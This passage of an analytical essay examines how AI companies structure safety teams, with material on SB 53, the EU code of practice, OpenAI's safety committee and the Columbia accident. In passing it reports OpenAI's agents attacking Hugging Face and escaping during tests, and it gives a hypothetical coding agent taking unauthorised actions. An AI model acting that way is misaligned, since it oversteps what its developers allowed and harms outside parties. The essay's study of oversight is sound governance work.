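A company also loses specialist knowledge when it splits up a separate team. Four experts on biological weapons who work together can criticise each other's tests and train a fifth. If the company spreads them over four product groups, each will work for a manager who can't tell a good biological test from a bad one. When one of them leaves, that manager may well replace her with a strong engineer who knows no biology, and the test will keep producing reassuring results.

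All of this depends on a central team being independent, and a separate name and a box on the organisation chart do not guarantee that.

### Opposite moves, both unpopular

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI put its safety teams under a vice-president who also runs research, and critics complained that the staff had lost independence. Meanwhile, Google was preparing to move a responsibility team out of DeepMind, and its members complained that they would lose access. Both complaints can be right, because working closely with the people who build models can give a safety team more access but less independence.

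A safety team can have access, independence, both or neither. Google's staff feared losing both, while OpenAI's staff had little independence even before the July merger.

| Arrangement | Access | Independence |
|---|---|---|
| Tester whom a product manager hires and promotes | Good | Poor |
| OpenAI's safety teams since July 2026 | Probably good | Limited: research and safety share a vice-president |
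| Superalignment, 2023–24 | Worked with GPT-4 but was short of computing power | Set its own agenda, but research managers controlled extra computing power |
| Google's responsibility team after its planned move | Worse, its members expected | Free of Gemini's managers, but under the global affairs division |

Some structures try to provide both independence and access. In the simplest, a tester works with the training team every day, but a central head of safety hires her, sets her pay and decides on her promotion. The training team's manager can comment on her work but doesn't make those decisions. This is cheap and keeps her access, but after two years with the same engineers she may start to see things their way. Moving testers to a different training team every year or so would help, though they would lose some of the knowledge that made them useful.

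A company can instead keep a central team and give it written rights to a copy of every major model version within, say, two days, and to a fixed share of the company's computing power. These rights have to be specific, unlike OpenAI's promise to its Superalignment team.

A third option is a board committee above all the managers. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has final approval over safety decisions, and Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at the company, joined it in September 2026, according to *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. Directors are more independent of a launch than any employee. But they see a model mostly through reports that employees write, so the committee depends on employees with the access to find a problem and the freedom to describe it bluntly.

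### Three lines of defence

Banks and many other firms try to deal with this by dividing responsibility for risk among what are known as the three lines of defence. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), Jonas Schuett suggested how AI companies could adopt this approach.

- **Operating teams** are the researchers and product developers. They create the risks, so they are responsible for managing them day to day.
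- **The risk function** includes specialists in risk, compliance and ethics. They advise the operating teams, watch what those teams do and challenge their conclusions.
- **Internal audit** checks whether the other two are doing their jobs and reports to the board, so that the directors don't depend entirely on managers for information.

Schuett argued that the model could expose risks nobody was managing, make existing safety practices work better and help a board oversee its executives. The model also calls for both embedded and central staff, which makes the choice between them less stark.

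For example, a company might want to launch a coding agent, and its rules might allow the agent to take an unauthorised action in at most one run in 1,000.

The training team tests the agent first. It sees two unauthorised actions in 3,000 runs, or 0.67 per 1,000, and recommends a launch.

The risk staff are less impressed, because they calculate that an agent with a true rate of 2 bad runs per 1,000, twice the limit, would still produce two or fewer in 3,000 runs about 6% of the time. They also notice that the agent never had internet access during the tests, so they run 2,000 tasks with a simulated connection and find nine unauthorised actions, or 4.5 per 1,000. The head of research objects that the new tasks were unusually tempting, which may be true.

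The chief executive has to decide. She knows that the head of risk can also go to the board, so she can't settle the matter in private. She postpones the launch by three weeks while the training team corrects the behaviour and both groups test again.

The internal auditors neither test the agent nor vote on the launch. Some months later, they review how the company made its last five release decisions. In one case, engineers trained a model for four more days after the risk staff finished testing it, so customers received a version nobody had checked. The auditors tell the board, which then requires a new test after any further training.

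The risk staff needed access to run their own 2,000 tasks. Without it, they could only have checked the arithmetic in the training team's figures. They also needed independence, because otherwise the head of research could have ended the discussion by calling their tasks unrealistic.

Microsoft has something like the first two lines in its product teams and its AI Red Team. But the model has a mixed record in banking. Arndorfer and Minto, whom Schuett cites, proposed a fourth line of outside supervisors and auditors. They thought that banks' risk staff often lacked independence and expertise. The British Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded in *Changing banking for good* (2013) that the three lines had promoted a "wholly misplaced sense of security", partly because the people who earned the revenue had more status than the people who checked them. An AI company that adopted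 all three lines could have the same problem.

### What the Columbia board found at NASA

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had hit its left wing during the launch. Engineers asked three times for photographs of the wing in orbit but never got them.

In its 2003 report, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board blamed NASA's organisation as well as the foam. NASA had a safety organisation, but the board found that its staff were passive in the meetings where engineers and managers discussed the foam. When a contractor questioned the damage analysis, a safety representative replied that it was adequate, and nobody pursued the matter. NASA's most senior safety official deferred to the shuttle's managers when asked about the photographs.

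The board traced this partly to money and authority. After the Challenger accident in 1986, another commission had told NASA to set up an independent safety office. NASA created the office at its headquarters, but safety staff elsewhere in the agency were still funded by the programmes they checked. The 2003 board recommended giving headquarters direct authority over the shuttle's safety staff, with its own resources. It also wanted a separate technical authority, with no responsibility for cost or schedule, to decide on any exception to the engineering rules.

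This case often appeals to people who favour separate teams, and the funding problem does resemble the position of embedded testers. But the board found that the safety staff lacked capability as well as independence. They knew too little about the foam to challenge the people who had studied it. The employees who worried most about the wing were engineers, who had the access and the knowledge but no authority to order photographs. A new boss alone would not have given the safety staff the knowledge to ask the right questions.

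The comparison with NASA fails in other ways too. NASA had a written rule against debris hitting the shuttle and had grown used to breaking it, so an independent authority would have had a clear rule to enforce. AI companies have few rules that precise, because nobody can yet specify in engineering terms what it means for a model not to deceive people. A shuttle is also most dangerous in flight, so the launch decision is a natural point for a check. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them, before any launch decision. A separate team that waits for the finished model will catch such dangers too late, even if it is fully independent.

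### David Robinson's case for redundancy

David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, made a similar comparison in October 2026 in an essay for The Atlantic explaining his resignation. He had led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches of its most advanced models, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), so he knew the company's procedures unusually well. Il Post's *Cosa ha raccontato il responsabile della sicurezza di OpenAI* (2026) describes him as the company's head of safety systems, but he did not hold that position.

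Robinson argued that OpenAI works by trial and error, which "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures get bigger as the models get more capable. He wanted AI companies to run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with careful planning and layers of redundancy. A nuclear plant has several parts that can do the same job, so that one broken part or one wrong button does not cause a meltdown. Robinson thought that AI companies had far less of this redundancy, even though an irreversible loss of control over AI would do much more damage than one meltdown. He wrote that in three and a half years he had never met a colleague who had experience keeping aircraft or reactors safe.

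Redundant safety checks help less when they fail for the same reason, and whether they do can depend on how a company arranges its teams. Suppose a company has two checks, each of which misses 10% of serious problems. If their failures are unrelated, both miss only 1% (0.1 × 0.1). But if one boss runs both checks, and in one release out of 20 he is under so much pressure that he approves everything, the share that both miss rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 6%, nearly six times as high.

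By this reasoning, a second team adds less safety than it seems to if it reports to the same vice-president as the first or runs the same tests on the same tasks.

Robinson wrote more about culture than about reporting lines. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him calling his former colleagues smart and hard-working, but he thought the company wasn't taking enough care as it "sprints from one launch to the next". He made two main recommendations: borrowing what aviation and nuclear power already know, and not building markedly stronger systems until there is a science that can ensure they make safe choices when nobody is watching. With the second, he admitted that the first won't be enough. A nuclear engineer can measure how often a pump breaks and install a spare, but Robinson called the industry's tests of a model's values "coarse", and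 several coarse tests can all miss the same problem.

Pusateri replied that OpenAI makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to. He also promised stronger security in testing and more work with outside evaluators, who would add some useful redundancy because they don't work for OpenAI's managers. His statement did not address Robinson's point about hiring people from other safety-critical industries.

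OpenAI had some evidence on its side. As Constantin noted, it shelved a launch of its Astra model that same week because the model had failed the company's own safety tests. Critics of the July merger might have thought this unlikely, so it deserves weight. But it doesn't show how the merged structure handles a borderline result, where a manager can more easily persuade herself that the model is safe. It's also unclear whether a tester who reported to the vice-president forced the decision or someone above them both did.

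Other readers were unmoved by the essay. 凤凰网 quoted online comments that Robinson had found his conscience after making his money, and that people who write such letters should disclose their shares. Bot Mutiny reported that he had hired a public-relations firm, which he acknowledged in the essay. Disclosure is a fair request, but his wealth has no bearing on how many safety engineers OpenAI has hired from the nuclear industry, a number the company could publish.

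The best arrangement is probably for embedded staff to find and fix problems, and for a smaller separate group, with its own budget and early access to the same models, to help decide what to release. The evidence from NASA and the banks supports this combination more than either arrangement alone, but none of it comes from a company that trains AI.

### What evidence could settle it?

Comparing OpenAI and Google could be fairly useful, because they moved staff in opposite directions within about two months of each other. For every safety objection in the year before and the year after its move, each company could record when the staff first saw the model, when they objected, who made the decision and what changed. If the time between a model's training and the staff first seeing it grew at Google, the team's fears about access were justified. The fears about independence were justified if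 objections at OpenAI stopped reaching anyone above the vice-president.

A count of objections would be misleading, since fewer objections could mean that the models had improved or that the staff had given up objecting. To avoid this problem, a company could train 20 small models, each with a different hidden flaw, and give copies to embedded testers and to a central team as if they were ordinary work. Outside evaluators would choose the flaws so that no manager knew what they were.

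The company should then count how many flaws each group found and how many it either fixed or reported to the person deciding on the release. If the embedded testers found 16 flaws and dealt with eight, while the central team found 11 and dealt with ten, the embedded testers would have had better access, but the central team would have let fewer flaws through.

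## What can stop a company from dissolving such a team?

No law in California or the European Union requires an AI company to keep a separate safety team. Both have rules on how large developers should manage catastrophic risks, but the companies decide who does the work and whom those people report to. A committee of OpenAI's nonprofit board has more direct power because it can stop a release. Ratings and staff campaigns can only pressure a company.

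### What SB 53 requires

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) places its heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects, including "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes". The law has no other requirement about how a company organises its safety staff.

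The company needs people to assess models for catastrophic risk, send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. These people could work in one central team or be spread across 20 departments.

The duty to comply is the strongest part, because it makes a company's own promises binding. If a company promises in its framework that a named team will review every model, it can't simply drop the team. But it can rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, and nobody has to approve the justification. This gives companies a reason to be vague, since if they never mention a team in the framework, they won't have to change it when they dissolve the team.

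Under OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group is responsible for judging whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI wrote its newer *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy California's SB 53. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, calls the newer document a "watered-down version" and says it omits, among other things, the advisory group's responsibilities. OpenAI describes the newer document as meeting baseline legal requirements and the older one as sometimes going further. If so, California probably can't fine OpenAI for breaking some of its stronger promises.

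The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. In August 2026 The Next Web put OpenAI's annual revenue rate at more than $40 billion, or about $1 million every 13 minutes. The publicity from a lawsuit would probably worry the company more than the fine.

Critics have accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least twice. One accusation, in February 2026, concerned safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI replied that the model could not work independently for long enough to need them, and cited the judgement of its Safety Advisory Group (Fortune, 2026). Being able to cite internal experts in this way gives a company a modest reason to keep some. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog, said that OpenAI had not published promised assessments of risks such as loss of control, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's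 AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). Neither complaint was about how OpenAI organised its teams.

SB 53 also has a gap. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law did not cover the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, and that its sponsor, Scott Wiener, called that omission a mistake. OpenAI had opposed the law, but *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company asked the state that August to strengthen it, including by adding independent audits. Auditors might notice if a reorganisation had weakened the testing, but only after it had happened.

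The state can also investigate and sue. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack and subpoenaed OpenAI in late September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In November he sued the company, accusing it of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could endanger the public, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026).

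### Whistleblowers

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A company may not punish them for reporting what they have reasonable cause to believe is a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it, and share the reports with directors and officers every quarter. Luskin (2025) criticised the law's whistleblower protections but welcomed this secure channel.

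These provisions protect employees only if they take their concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them, or a colleague with authority to investigate. Outside evaluators such as METR are not included, so the provisions would not obviously help someone dismissed for how he communicated with METR, which is the reason Tomek Korbak says OpenAI gave for dismissing him. He would have a better case if he had also reported a danger to his managers and could connect that report to his dismissal.

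An employee who sues must first show that their report was probably a contributing factor in the punishment. The company must then prove, by the much stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have punished the employee anyway. A court can also order the company to stop the punishment while the case continues.

The ban on retaliating against whistleblowers may be the only part of SB 53 that could apply directly to a reorganisation. If a company broke up a team because its members had reported a danger, those members could argue that the break-up was retaliation. They would need evidence of the motive, and a company could usually point to a wider restructuring already under way. No such case is publicly known.

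None of this helps ethics staff much. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. If an auditor finds that a classifier wrongly flags one dialect three times as often as another, that bias does not meet the definition. California's general whistleblower law can still protect her if she reports what she reasonably believes is illegal discrimination, but some serious harms are legal.

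### The European code and the executive who monitors risk

The European Union's code for general-purpose AI goes further into a company's structure. In the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), companies commit to assigning four responsibilities for systemic risks, the most severe risks of the most capable models:

- **Oversight** of the whole process, for instance by a board committee.
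- **Ownership** of the risks by the executives who run research and products.
- **Support and monitoring**, which includes carrying out risk assessments.
- **Assurance** to the board that the process works, for instance from internal auditors.

This closely resembles the three lines of defence that Schuett proposed, with a board above them. It requires no named team. But a company is presumed to comply if it meets several conditions, including that the executive in charge of monitoring does not also run research or product development.

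That condition matters for OpenAI, which publicly summarizes its arrangements under the code in its Frontier Governance Framework. Since July 2026 Mia Glaese has been vice-president of both research and safety. If OpenAI relied on her for the monitoring role, it would have trouble claiming the presumption. But it could give the role to another executive or show that it met the commitment in some other way. The merger is therefore not itself a breach, but regulators would have good reason to ask who does the monitoring.

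Under the code, a company's leaders must also oversee the allocation of enough staff, money, information and computing power to the people responsible for these risks. Nobody outside OpenAI could enforce its promise to give Superalignment 20% of its computing power. The code sets no percentage, but a regulator could ask why a team's requests for chips kept being turned down.

A company must describe in its framework who is responsible for what. When it updates the framework, it has to record how and why, and give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the change. The AI Office would learn of a major change in responsibilities, but the company doesn't need its permission to make one.

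According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the code is optional because companies can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since 2 August 2026. The code also does little to protect a fairness team. OpenAI's framework covers hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, so the company could close a team that audits for bias without changing the framework.

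### Who could object at OpenAI?

When OpenAI converted its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation in October 2025, it made commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) kept the Safety and Security Committee under the nonprofit that controls the corporation. The committee can require safety measures, "up to and including halting the release of models", even when OpenAI's own thresholds would allow a release. On safety matters, its members may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' interests.

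The committee has used this power. According to Not For Private Gain, the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the Musk trial that it had formally asked for a delay twice and that its requests for more data had held up other models. He said nobody had pushed back. This is better evidence than exists for either of Google DeepMind's councils, although Kolter didn't say which models the committee delayed or why.

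The committee's power over teams is less clear. Under the memorandum, the committee is to have an "effective approval right" over the corporation's actions on safety and security, which include its "processes and practices" for developing and releasing models. A director could reasonably argue that deciding who compares test results before a launch is one of those processes, and an executive could reasonably reply that reporting lines are a matter for management. The contract that sets out the right might settle the question, but OpenAI has not published it.

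The attorneys general have less say over staffing. OpenAI must give California 21 days' notice before its nonprofit agrees to a change of control, a change to the corporation's mission, a reduction in the nonprofit's rights, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. It must also give advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority. Delaware is entitled to notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). OpenAI could move every safety tester to a new department without clearly being required to notify either state.

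There is no public sign that the committee or either attorney general opposed the July merger or the division of Preparedness work, though the committee may have asked questions in private. It is unclear how much its members hear. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to the tests that later led to the Hugging Face attack, but advised that stopping the tests "was not required". Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier escapes.

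The coalition also found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the corporation, and the committee's members are part-time. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen had already called the nonprofit's control "illusory" when the deal was announced. Kolter's two delays suggest that this was too strong, but the committee could do much more with its own experts. The memorandum requires the corporation to provide the staff and resources that the nonprofit reasonably needs, and if they disagree, the nonprofit's board decides. The board could use that right to build a small testing group that product managers could not break up.

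### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the company's directors, and its trustees may not directly hold company stock, according to Fortune's October 2026 report on Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public. A single share, held through a company belonging to the seven co-founders, carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else, so public shareholders who opposed a reorganisation could not outvote the founders.

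The trustees could elect directors who were willing to overrule the chief executive. That might help against years of neglect, but it is a slow way to save one team, whose members would probably have new managers and projects before the new directors met. The trust is not publicly known to have objected to a reorganisation, but it helped Anthropic develop the research agenda of the Anthropic Institute, so the trustees may have more influence through advice than through elections.

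### Ratings, unions and trust

Campaigners have objected to reorganisations more openly than anyone with formal power has. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign website that rates OpenAI's conduct in the year after its restructuring, criticises the company for dissolving four safety teams. That count is questionable because OpenAI disputes that it closed Preparedness, and Mission Alignment was not a technical safety team. The site also says Preparedness closed just before the Hugging Face attack, whereas the Financial Times dated the closure to the end of July, after OpenAI had disclosed the attack.

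When he joined OpenAI's safety committee, Paul Christiano wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". That would be a better basis for ratings, giving more weight to delayed launches and outsiders' test results than to the number of teams on an organisation chart.

Employees can put pressure on a company. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that about 300 of Google DeepMind's London staff were trying to join the Communication Workers Union, and employees have since campaigned for Google to recognise a union. British law can compel an employer to bargain with a recognised union over pay, hours and holidays, but not over who manages a safety team. An employer must also consult the union before large redundancies, but that wouldn't help if the company moved people without dismissing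 them.

A recognized union could still help such a team. When members of DeepMind's responsibility team asked to stay with its research groups, a union could have made a single request for all of them. It could also have called a strike if it had enough support and there was a lawful dispute over their working conditions.

The AI researcher Andreas Kirsch argued in 2026 that trust is no substitute for governance. Events at DeepMind that year support his argument. Demis Hassabis doubted that governance boards worked, so staff had to rely on his judgement, and he had stopped running the laboratory by the time Google announced the responsibility team's transfer. He might have approved the move too, but employees who had trusted him had no written commitment to hold his successor to.

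### Dividing a team of 24

Suppose a company has 24 people testing for catastrophic risks, eight each on biological weapons, hacking and self-improving AI. It moves them to its product, security and research departments, and nobody loses a job. The company is subject to SB 53, follows the European code, and has a committee like OpenAI's, a trust like Anthropic's and a recognised union in London. Its framework contains the sentence "The Catastrophic Risk Team compares all three sets of results before each launch."

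| Constraint | Does the split trigger it? | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53: framework | Yes, because it names the team | The company must amend the framework and publish its reasons within 30 days, or risk a fine |
| SB 53: whistleblowers | Only if a tester reports a danger or a breach | The company may not punish her |
| European code | Yes, if the split changes the responsibilities in the framework | The AI Office gets the updated framework within five business days |
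| Safety committee | Arguably | It can ask questions, claim a right of approval or halt the next release |
| Notice to attorneys general | Probably not | None, unless the committee loses authority |
| Trust | No | The trustees can choose different directors later |
| Ratings and union | No formal trigger | Bad publicity, or a collective complaint |

The company amends its framework to read "Qualified staff assess each model before launch" and gives efficiency as the reason. Two months later, a new model scores just below the limit in all three subjects. Each department reports a pass, and nobody compares the results. Launching without that comparison would have been a violation under the original wording, with a penalty of up to $1 million, but it probably isn't one under the new wording.

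A hacking tester hears about the other two results from a former teammate. If she has reasonable cause to think the combination is dangerous, SB 53 protects her when she tells her manager or the attorney general. The committee could stop the launch only if her warning reached it in time.

The company could have made the split harder by adding another sentence to the original framework: "Nobody may change the testers' reporting line without the safety committee's written consent." SB 53 would have made that promise binding unless the company deleted the sentence and publicly explained why.
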